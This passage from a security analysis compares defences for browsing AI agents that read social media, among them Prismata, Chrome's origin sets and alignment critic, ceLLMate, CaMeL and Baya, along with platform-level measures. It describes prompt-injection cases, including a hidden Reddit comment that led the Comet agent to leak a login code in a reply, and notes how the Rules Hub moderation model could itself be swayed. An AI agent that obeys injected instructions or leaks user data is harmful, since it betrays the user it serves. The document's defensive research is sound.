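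The labels can be wrong too. On 20 pages that a human expert also labeled, about 1% to 7% of the elements each model let through were ones the expert would have blocked. One such error is enough for an attack to succeed if it exposes the button the attacker needs. Prismata also raised the model cost of 20 tasks from $1.11 to $1.62, even with caching. The models' combined running time rose about two and a half times, although some requests ran in parallel.

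In the Comet attack, Prismata's gate should disable the reply box, since the agent doesn't need it to write a summary. But Prismata defends against attacks within one site, and its gate covers actions on page elements, so keeping a hijacked agent out of the user's email requires a limit on which sites it can visit.

### Chrome: limits on which sites an agent can use

Google's design for Gemini in Chrome, which Parker described in December 2025, limits what the agent may do through Agent Origin Sets. For each task, the browser keeps two lists of origins. The agent can read content from origins on the read-only list but can't act on them. It can also click and type on origins on the read-writable list. The model doesn't receive content from a frame whose origin is on neither list.

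A separate gating function, which isn't exposed to untrusted web content, decides which origins belong to the task. The planning model can't add an origin without that function's approval. Chrome also limits the addresses the model writes to known public ones, because a made-up address could contain private data.

If a user asks the agent to summarize a Reddit thread, Reddit would be on the read-only list and Gmail would be on neither list. The Comet attack would fail because the agent could neither read the user's email nor post the reply. The malicious comment would still reach the model, because it has the same origin as the rest of Reddit. If the user's task includes posting on Reddit, the agent can also access direct messages and the reply box, so the origin sets would confine the damage to Reddit but not prevent it.

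Google covers part of this gap with a second model, the User Alignment Critic. The critic checks whether each proposed action serves the user's goal and can veto those that don't. It receives only metadata about the action and no unfiltered web content, so instructions in a comment can't reach it directly. After a veto, the planning model tries something else, and can return control to the user after repeated failures.

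The critic should stop an agent that opens direct messages while looking for dishwasher advice. Stolen text is harder to catch in a reply that the user asked the agent to post, because posting a reply is part of the task. Parker acknowledges that the critic has less context than the planning model, and gives no figures for how many attacks the critic catches.

Google's first version of this design tracked only the read-writable list, which fits Roesner and Kohlbrenner's finding in early 2026 that Gemini in Chrome still read frames from other origins. By August, the published design had changed little. Berschadski (2026) describes the same critic and origin limits in *Future Mode Part 2* but does not say whether Chrome now keeps a separate read-only list. Most of the additions are for companies. Their rules against data leaks now apply to agents as well as employees, an agent cannot open data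 that the employee using it may not see, and the browsing history marks the background pages an agent visited.

Since July 2026, Google's assistant Gemini Spark has been able, with the user's permission, to use saved credentials and the accounts the user has signed in to in Chrome (Sood, 2026, *Gemini Spark now works with Chrome*). An origin limit matters more for an agent with this access, because a mistake by the gating function could expose any of those accounts.

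### ceLLMate: limits on requests

An origin limit cannot allow an agent to read a thread but block it from deleting an account, because both actions use the same site. Meng and colleagues separate the two by checking the requests the browser sends to the site's server. The browser sends a recognizable form of request when the agent posts a comment, whatever the agent clicks to do it.

ceLLMate, a system by Meng and colleagues, relies on an agent sitemap, a list that matches each kind of request on a site to a named action such as placing an order. They expect the site's developers to write this list, along with policies that allow, forbid or restrict each action. A policy can limit both how much the agent spends and how often it uses that permission, since an agent with a $50 limit per order could otherwise place two orders of $49.

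When the user states a task, a language model chooses the smallest set of policies that the task needs. The model works only from the user's words and the policies' descriptions, so no web page can influence the choice. The user then confirms the policies, which stay fixed until the user changes them. A browser extension blocks actions that the chosen policies don't allow and keeps the agent away from unrelated sites.

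Three leading models chose the right policies for 94% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the type of website. To test ceLLMate's blocking, Meng and colleagues wrote scripts that behaved like a completely hijacked agent. The scripts pursued WASP's 12 attacker goals on GitLab, and ceLLMate blocked all of them. Page navigation took between 7.25% and 15% longer, which a user would hardly notice compared with the time the agent's model takes.

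Meng and colleagues left out WASP's goals for Reddit. They explain that these goals are mainly phishing and harassment, where commenting is a legitimate action and only the content is harmful. This is a serious gap for social media. ceLLMate would block the reply in the Comet attack if a summarizer's policies allowed only reading. But if the policies allowed commenting, a comment containing a login code would look like any other permitted comment.

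The fixed permissions also make the agent less flexible. If a user asks for a coffee maker without naming a shop, the agent gets no permissions, and protection is incomplete on sites without a complete sitemap. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) describes a related system, COBRA, that uses approved sitemaps to distinguish between operations on the same site, which a limit on hosts cannot do. The paper lists checking the meaning of free-form text as an open problem.

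### Programs written before the agent reads anything

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, from 2025, limits which actions an agent can take and in what order. A language model turns the user's request into a program before reading any outside material. An ordinary software interpreter then runs the program, and a quarantined model reads untrusted text where the program calls for it.

Suppose an employee asks an assistant to forward the latest complaint about leaks to the repair team. The program fetches the complaints, has the quarantined model pick the right one, and sends it to the team's address. A hostile complaint may cause the model to pick it, but it can't trigger a second email, because the program sends only one. The interpreter also checks each value against rules about where it may go, which could forbid sending customer records to an address that came from a complaint.

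CaMeL rules out plans that depend on what the agent reads, and it assumes that each tool has a known effect, such as sending an email. Villa and Tan note that one can't tell what clicking an element will do without knowing the page. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* works around this with a plan that has branches for what the screen might show, but this leaves it open to branch steering.

*Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving web agents named operations instead of clicks. A site, or a developer working on its behalf, would provide functions such as "get comments" and "post reply". A model would write a program from these functions before any web content arrived. Posts could then fill in values or determine which existing branch the program takes, but couldn't add an action.

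The protection comes from writing the whole program before reading any reviews, not from the functions alone. Piet and colleagues explain that when an ordinary agent fetches reviews through a trusted function, a hostile review can still lead it to call the function that adds something to the cart.

To see how much this approach rules out, six annotators reviewed 860 WebArena tasks. They judged that a fixed program could do 81% of them without using a language model while it runs. The other 19% needed a quarantined model to interpret text, for example to find posts that recommend a single book. None needed a new plan partway through. But these are benchmark tasks with clear goals, and the annotators assumed that every site had a complete set of functions, while the forum's existing interface covers only 33% of its 129 tasks.

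In *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm*, Chow, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a working agent of this kind, called Baya. They first wrote the missing functions for four sites by hand, since the forum's interface had no way to vote or reply. For each task, a model writes a Python program and tests it on simulated responses, with no access to the site. A separate process then runs the program. If it fails, the model receives an error message without any website content and can revise the program up to three times.

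Baya completed 77.8% of 581 ordinary tasks. An agent that chose each step as it went completed 66.7% with the same structured functions, and 55.1% with only a browser. Planning ahead therefore didn't make the agent less useful on these sites, and the functions probably made its work easier. On GitLab, Baya completed 92.9% of tasks, compared with 75.3% for Untrusted Content Masking.

No attack from WASP influenced Baya's actions. Chow and colleagues compare this with attack success rates of 16.2% and 25.5% for the ordinary agents, but those rates count any attack that influenced an agent, even if it was not completed. Attacks were completed in only one of the 12 combinations of ordinary agent, model and site, at a rate of 5.6%. The stronger argument for Baya is its design, which prevents a post from adding an action.

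In the same security test, Baya's success at the user's own forum tasks depended on the model. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, it completed 61.1% of them, while the ordinary agents completed 91.7% and 100%. With each of the two other models, it completed more than either ordinary agent. An average task took Baya about five and a half minutes and cost $0.70, compared with one minute and $0.16 for the browser-only agent. Reusing programs for common tasks would reduce the time and cost, but somebody still has to build the functions for every site and update them whenever the site changes.

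| Design | What it limits | When the limit takes effect | What the user gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prismata | Elements on a page | On each new page | Some ordinary tasks, and possibly buttons inside comments |
| Chrome's origin sets | Sites | During the task, as the gating function approves each site | Sites that the gating function wrongly excludes |
| ceLLMate | Kinds of request | Before browsing, after the user's consent | Vague requests, and full protection on sites without a complete sitemap |
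| CaMeL | Order of actions, and where data may go | Before the agent reads anything | Plans that depend on what it reads |
| Baya | All operations on a site | Before the agent reads anything | Speed, sites without prepared functions, and tasks that posts themselves define |

### What users can catch

Some useful tasks need more power than any of these limits should allow automatically. Under Meta's Agents Rule of Two, published in October 2025, an agent should have at most two of three properties within one session: it processes untrusted input, it has access to private data or sensitive systems, or it can change things or communicate with the outside. If a task requires all three, the agent should work under human supervision, which might mean that a person has to approve its actions.

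The rule resembles Willison's trifecta but covers more than data theft, because it also applies to changes such as deleting files and spending money. Agents that read social media always have the first property, exposure to untrusted input. A summarizer may therefore read a private timeline or publish posts, but it needs supervision to do both. An agent that sorts complaints and has access to customer records shouldn't send public replies without supervision.

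Two properties can still be enough for harm, as the remoteli.io bot showed without access to any private data.

According to Parker, Chrome's agent needs the user's approval before it opens certain sensitive sites, such as banks, and before it signs in with a saved password. It also tries to pause for confirmation before purchases, payments, messages and other consequential actions. Berschadski's examples of consequential actions are contracts, financial transactions and mass emails. Neither mentions public comments, which the Comet attack used to send out the stolen data.

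How much approval prompts protect users depends on whether they read what they approve. Trail of Bits expects that when a browser asks users to review the text that goes to the model, they will accept long documents without reading them. This is only an opinion, but research on phone permissions, which ceLLMate's consent dialog is partly based on, supports the concern. In a 2012 study of Android users, Felt and colleagues found that only 17% of participants paid attention to permissions while installing an app. The figure doesn't carry over directly to browsing agents, because people may be more careful about a single payment than about a routine installation screen.

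Asking the user for confirmation is most useful when the requested action doesn't fit the task. Someone who asked for a summary and then gets a request to post a reply has good reason to stop. An employee who approves eighty replies to customers a day expects another reply, and has to read its text to notice that something is wrong. ceLLMate's dialog asks only once, before the agent has read anything hostile, but the user then approves commenting in general without seeing the comment itself. An agent that monitors a brand overnight may have nobody to ask for approval.

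### An attack that stays within the task

Suppose a user asks an agent to read a thread about dishwashers and order the model under $600 that owners recommend most. A seller posing as several different owners has posted comments that praise a poor machine but contain no instructions.

Prismata has to leave the comments readable and the order button usable because the task needs both. Chrome permits access to the forum and the shop, and the critic receives a proposal to buy a dishwasher, as the user asked. ceLLMate allows one order under $600. A program written in advance counts the recommendations and selects the seller's machine. When the agent asks for confirmation, the user sees a dishwasher at an acceptable price and has little reason to refuse.

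Villa and Tan exclude fake reviews from their scope, calling them a moderation problem that predates web agents. Piet and colleagues likewise exclude content that would also mislead a person. They do include a review that tells the agent to ignore the user's budget. A fixed program helps against that because the budget is part of the code, which no review can change.

Limits therefore reduce what the seller can gain. The false praise can't make the agent spend $2,000, order a second machine or open the user's mail. But the seller can still use it to sell one bad dishwasher to each user who asks. The forum is better placed than the agent to notice that one person wrote all the praise.

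## How does the design of a platform change the risk?

The people who run a forum have information about a comment that an agent reading it usually lacks, such as the age of the account, the source of the comment's votes and how many other threads contain the same text. They also decide who may comment. Most of these design choices predate browsing agents, so some of the best evidence about them comes from spam and vote fraud.

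### Who may reply, and what an account costs

Reply settings protect a timeline summarizer most. If a user limits replies on a thread to people they follow, a stranger can't add a comment to the page the summarizer will read. The setting doesn't protect a brand monitor, which searches the whole platform for a company's name. A complaint sorter has to accept mentions from anyone, since customers with a problem won't have been approved in advance.

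In February 2026, X restricted replies sent by programs. According to OpenTweet (2026), which sells a posting service, X's programming interface (API) now accepts a reply only if the account being replied to has already mentioned or quoted the replying account. PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that Enterprise customers and public utility apps are exempt. The rule makes it harder to post hostile replies automatically across popular threads, but it doesn't affect people who type comments by hand. Brave steered the Comet browser with a single comment.

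For the same reason, the difficulty of getting an account is a small obstacle to injection, though a larger one for the dishwasher seller who wants to pose as a dozen satisfied owners. Many Reddit communities require a minimum account age or a minimum of karma, the points users earn from others' votes. Hutchinson (2026), in *Reddit expands test of moderation tools*, reports that Reddit wants communities to rely less on these thresholds, which it calls invisible barriers for new users, and more on automatic detection of abuse. Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026) points out that Reddit asks users to prove they are human only when it already suspects a bot. A stricter check would reduce fake crowds, but a human attacker would still pass it.

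### Text that people don't see

About 70% of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found were in parts of a page or server response that a browser doesn't display, such as headers, code comments and metadata. Someone posting on a social network can't write in most of those places, because the platform's developers control them. The figure is therefore better evidence about site operators than about commenters, who can hide text only where the platform allows it.

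A spoiler tag hid Chaikin and Sahib's comment from the user but not from Comet. A collapsed comment does the same if the page already contains its text, though an agent that works from screenshots won't receive the comment until something expands it. Image descriptions, written for screen reader users, are part of the accessibility tree, but most sighted users never see them.

Hidden text also weakens moderation, since readers can't report what they haven't seen. A platform can't reasonably remove image descriptions, because blind users need them. An agent's software could instead leave out spoilers and collapsed comments unless the user asks for them. The agent's summary would lose very little, and an attacker would have to put instructions where other people might notice them.

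If a platform lets users edit posts but checks them only when they first appear, an agent may later read text that was never checked. Checking posts again after each edit would prevent this, and keeping old versions would preserve the kind of evidence that disappeared in the Grok wallet theft.

### Seventeen days at the top of Moltbook

Ranking affects how many agents receive a post and how often. On Moltbook, Zenity Labs found posts that had stayed near the top of the "Hot" list for more than 17 days. Many of the leading posts had between 43,000 and 113,000 comments. The site's public code refers to a formula that should move posts down the list as they age, so the live site either used something else or applied it badly.

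The comment counts resulted from this stagnation. Agents kept fetching the same posts and commenting on them again, whereas a second vote from the same agent canceled its first. A post with 100,000 comments therefore had far fewer than 100,000 readers.

New posts were visible only briefly. Cryptocurrency spam arrived in the main forum every few seconds, and at worst it pushed an ordinary post out of the 15 newest in less than a minute. Elsewhere in the same report, Zenity Labs puts this time at five to ten minutes. An agent that fetches the 15 newest posts every half hour has about a 3% chance of catching a post that stays there for one minute, and a 17% to 33% chance if the post stays for five to ten minutes. An agent that checks every few hours has a much smaller chance. By contrast, a post that stays in the "Hot" list for 17 days is there for 816 half-hourly checks.

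The faulty ranking therefore gave agents some accidental protection from new hostile posts. Zenity Labs estimated that a new post would have needed about 1,100 upvotes in under a minute to reach the top ten. But the spam buried legitimate posts just as quickly, and a hostile post already at the top would have reached the same agents day after day. With normal rotation, more posts reach the top and none stays there for weeks.

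Moltbook also limited how often an account could post. A new account could post once every two hours on its first day and once every 30 minutes after that. An account that repeated a post was suspended for 24 hours, then for a week if it did so again. These rules slowed Zenity's researchers but didn't stop their experiment, which used a harmless link.

Limiting how often an account can post is a weak defense, because a single well-placed post can be enough to hijack an agent. Duplicate checks work better against the injections already on the web, most of which come from a few dozen templates. These checks should stop people who copy a known attack word for word, so they are worth having even if they miss attackers who write their own.

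On Reddit, votes help determine what people and AI systems find. Bloomberg's *Reddit Is Cracking Down on AI Marketing Slop With Its Own AI* (2026) reports that the site is among the sources AI chatbots cite most. According to Novaknown, an upvote costs 2 cents, and it takes about 20 of them, or 40 cents, to lift a planted post into the range that chatbots quote. Reddit removes nearly 2 million fake votes a day, according to MediaPost's *Reddit Infiltrated By Stealth AI In Brand Citation Race* (2026).

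That is a large number, but it doesn't show what share of bought votes survives. At these prices, Reddit would have to remove almost all bought votes to discourage a buyer. If it removed 95%, the same 20 votes would cost $8. Votes matter less to a summarizer that reads every comment in a thread than to one that reads only the top few.

### Whether an agent can post back

In the Comet attack, the agent leaked the login code in a reply, so an agent's ability to post is a risk even on a platform that screens posts well. X's *Automation rules*, updated in April 2026, require written approval for any AI reply bot. They allow one automated reply per interaction, and only to people who have asked for contact or clearly shown that they want it.

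These conditions protect bystanders from a hijacked complaint sorter, because messaging strangers would break the rules and the API would block the messages unless the sorter had an exemption. They give much less protection against the person who planted the complaint. That person appears to have invited a reply by tagging the company, so the agent could send the stolen data to the one account it is allowed to answer.

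A browsing agent doesn't need the API to post, because it can type into the reply box in the user's session. A platform could still ask for confirmation before it publishes something that looks like a login code, whoever typed it. People rarely have a good reason to post one, so the extra step would bother few users.

### Finding strangers' text from the page's structure

A page's markup often shows which parts contain text from strangers. Each comment sits inside an element with a tag and usually a class name, which developers use for styling. Models in the web study obeyed injections less often when they received this structure. Nikolić and colleagues tested whether a model could find user content from the structure alone.

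Before Claude Sonnet 4.5 received a page, every passage of text was replaced with a note of its length, and identifying details were removed from links and images. The model received this skeleton with a short description of the site and examples of what counts as untrusted. It wrote rules for selecting the untrusted regions, and in later rounds it looked for any it had missed. Instructions in a comment can't stop the model from labeling it untrusted, because the model never receives the comment's text.

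The researchers compared the results with human labels from three sites. They counted elements with the same tag and class as one group, so a thousand comments of the same kind would count once.

| Site | Groups that both people and the model marked | Groups that only the model marked | Groups that the model missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 99.3% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| Booking.com | 78.4% | 15.8% | 5.8% |
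| GitLab | 72.4% | 19.2% | 8.5% |

These are shares of all the groups that either people or the model marked. Of the groups that people marked, the model missed about 7% on Booking.com and 10.5% on GitLab.

The result for Reddit is excellent, but it depends on how Reddit currently builds its pages. Booking.com is harder because many of its class names are meaningless strings, and a redesign could make another site just as hard to label. Missing even one group can be serious if it contains, for example, the display name above every comment. The groups that only the model marked are a smaller problem, since masking them can hide useful parts of the page but doesn't expose the agent to injection.

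### Labels from the site itself

Nikolić and colleagues would prefer sites themselves to mark the untrusted regions of their pages. They compare this to Content Security Policy, a web standard that lets a site specify which scripts the browser may run. The browser blocks the rest, including a script that an attacker has inserted into a page.

With trust labels, a platform's developers would add an attribute to each component that displays outside text. The agent's browser would mask those regions, or restrict what the agent may do after reading them. If the site uses output encoding, a user couldn't remove the label by typing markup into a comment.

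Under the proposal, platforms would have to write the labels, and browser and agent makers would have to enforce them. Standards bodies would also have to agree on a common format, or each agent would need separate rules for every site. Enforcement is essential because the model may disregard a trust label that the software merely passes to it. Content Security Policy, by comparison, works because ordinary browser code applies it.

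Neither side gains much until the other acts. Adoption could still cover a large share of traffic quickly, because about 3,000 domains account for half of it, according to a figure Nikolić and colleagues cite. OpenAI already asks site owners to add accessibility labels so that Atlas can use their pages more reliably. But a platform trying to keep automated readers out may not want to help them, and labels that separate posts from menus would also help scrapers.

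### Reading posts through an official interface

An official interface avoids much of this labeling work. A program that requests a thread can receive each comment with the author, time and text in separate fields. The developer knows in advance what each function does, so the agent doesn't have to search a page of comments for the reply button. Ordinary code can use the fields before any model sees them, for example to skip comments from very new accounts or to send only the text to a quarantined model.

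Giving agents posts through an API isn't enough to protect them. Moltbook's agents fetched posts this way, and many still followed Zenity's link. Separate fields help only when the software keeps them apart and decides which model may receive each one. If the software puts the whole record into one context, the model receives the field names as text alongside the post.

The author field is also a risk because an outsider chooses the display name, which can itself contain an instruction. Even a correct account name can mislead, as it did when Bankrbot paid out of Grok's wallet.

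### What X and Reddit have published

Both platforms have told developers how automated software should access them. X bans scripting its website, with permanent suspension as a possible penalty, and instructs developers to use only its official API, without browser automation. Read literally, these rules would cover a browsing agent that clicks through X for its user.

The same rules make users ultimately responsible for what applications do with their accounts. X's *Updates to our Terms of Service* (2026) extends this responsibility, from October 9, to "features that perform autonomous actions on your behalf". It is unclear from the notice whether that means only X's own features. Either way, users could be held responsible for what their agents post when they follow instructions in a hostile comment.

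X's terms for 2026 also list prompt injection as misuse, according to CryptoSlate's *X claims the right to share your private AI chats with everyone*. The clause concerns attempts to bypass X's own controls, so it clearly covers an attack on one of X's AI features. It is less clear whether it covers a comment aimed at someone else's browser. X's automation rules ban spam and misleading links but don't specifically address hidden text.

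Reddit is closing several routes that automated readers have used. Constantin (2026), in *Reddit RSS feeds shut down on 13 November over AI scraping*, reports that public API access ends in March 2027, and that more than 14,000 apps and bots have registered to move to Reddit's own Developer Platform. Reddit will not replace RSS, a standard format for following new posts, except for moderation. It also hides more content from people who haven't logged in.

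Reddit's limits on logged-out viewing and data feeds are meant to stop scraping, but they also affect agent security. Running a summarizer logged out is one of the strongest protections for a user's accounts, and it becomes less useful as logged-out visitors see less. Someone who loses a data feed may also switch to an agent that reads the rendered page, where strangers' text is harder to separate from the rest of the content.

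Both platforms require labels on automated accounts. Reddit's is an "[App]" tag, which has appeared on account profiles since March 31, 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026). Such labels could help with the Bankrbot problem, since a payment program could refuse orders from labeled accounts. But they don't identify agents that work inside a person's account or agents that only read posts.

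Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, has said web agents might lead the company to ask users to prove they are human, according to TechYes' *Reddit human verification bots crackdown* (2026). The owner of a hijacked browser could honestly provide that proof without knowing what the agent was doing.

### Who should screen posts for machine readers

The best argument for screening by platforms is that deleting one hostile comment protects every agent that would have read it, including badly built ones. A platform can also spot the same text in a hundred threads. Reddit already has a suitable tool, called Rules Hub. *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules* (Horne, 2026) describes how it uses language models to judge whether a post violates the intent of a community's rule. Moderators choose whether it flags such posts or removes them. A community could write a rule against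 instructions addressed to AI agents, but Rules Hub also relies on a model that reads strangers' posts, so an attacker might write a post to influence its verdict.

Chaikin and Sahib say browser makers must have strong defenses before they release agents. A Reddit comment could expose a user's email only because Comet had access to that email, and Reddit had no part in granting that access. A platform also can't tell which agents will read a post or what those agents will be able to do.

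Mistakes by a platform also do more harm to ordinary speech. The phrase search by Khodayari and colleagues suggests how often a crude filter would be wrong. Excluding matches in HTTP headers, which commenters can't write, the search found about 22,450 matches on the open web, of which about 6,670 were real injections. A platform that deleted every match would have removed more than two harmless passages for each injection. A language model should do better, but it would still have to tell jokes and quoted warnings from real injections.

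If an agent's own filter removes a harmless comment by mistake, the comment is missing from one user's summary, while the same mistake by a platform hides it from everyone and costs its author a say in the discussion. This is a good reason for agent makers to have the main responsibility for limiting what a hostile post can do. But only platforms can act on fake accounts, bought votes and floods of copied posts.

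A platform could also leave a suspicious post up but flag it for machines, for example in an extra field of its official interface. This wouldn't affect human readers, and each agent's developer could decide what to do with the flag. But a flag on a real complaint could hurt its author. If the manufacturer's software skips flagged posts, the customer with the flooded kitchen will get no answer and won't know why, because the post will still appear online as usual.
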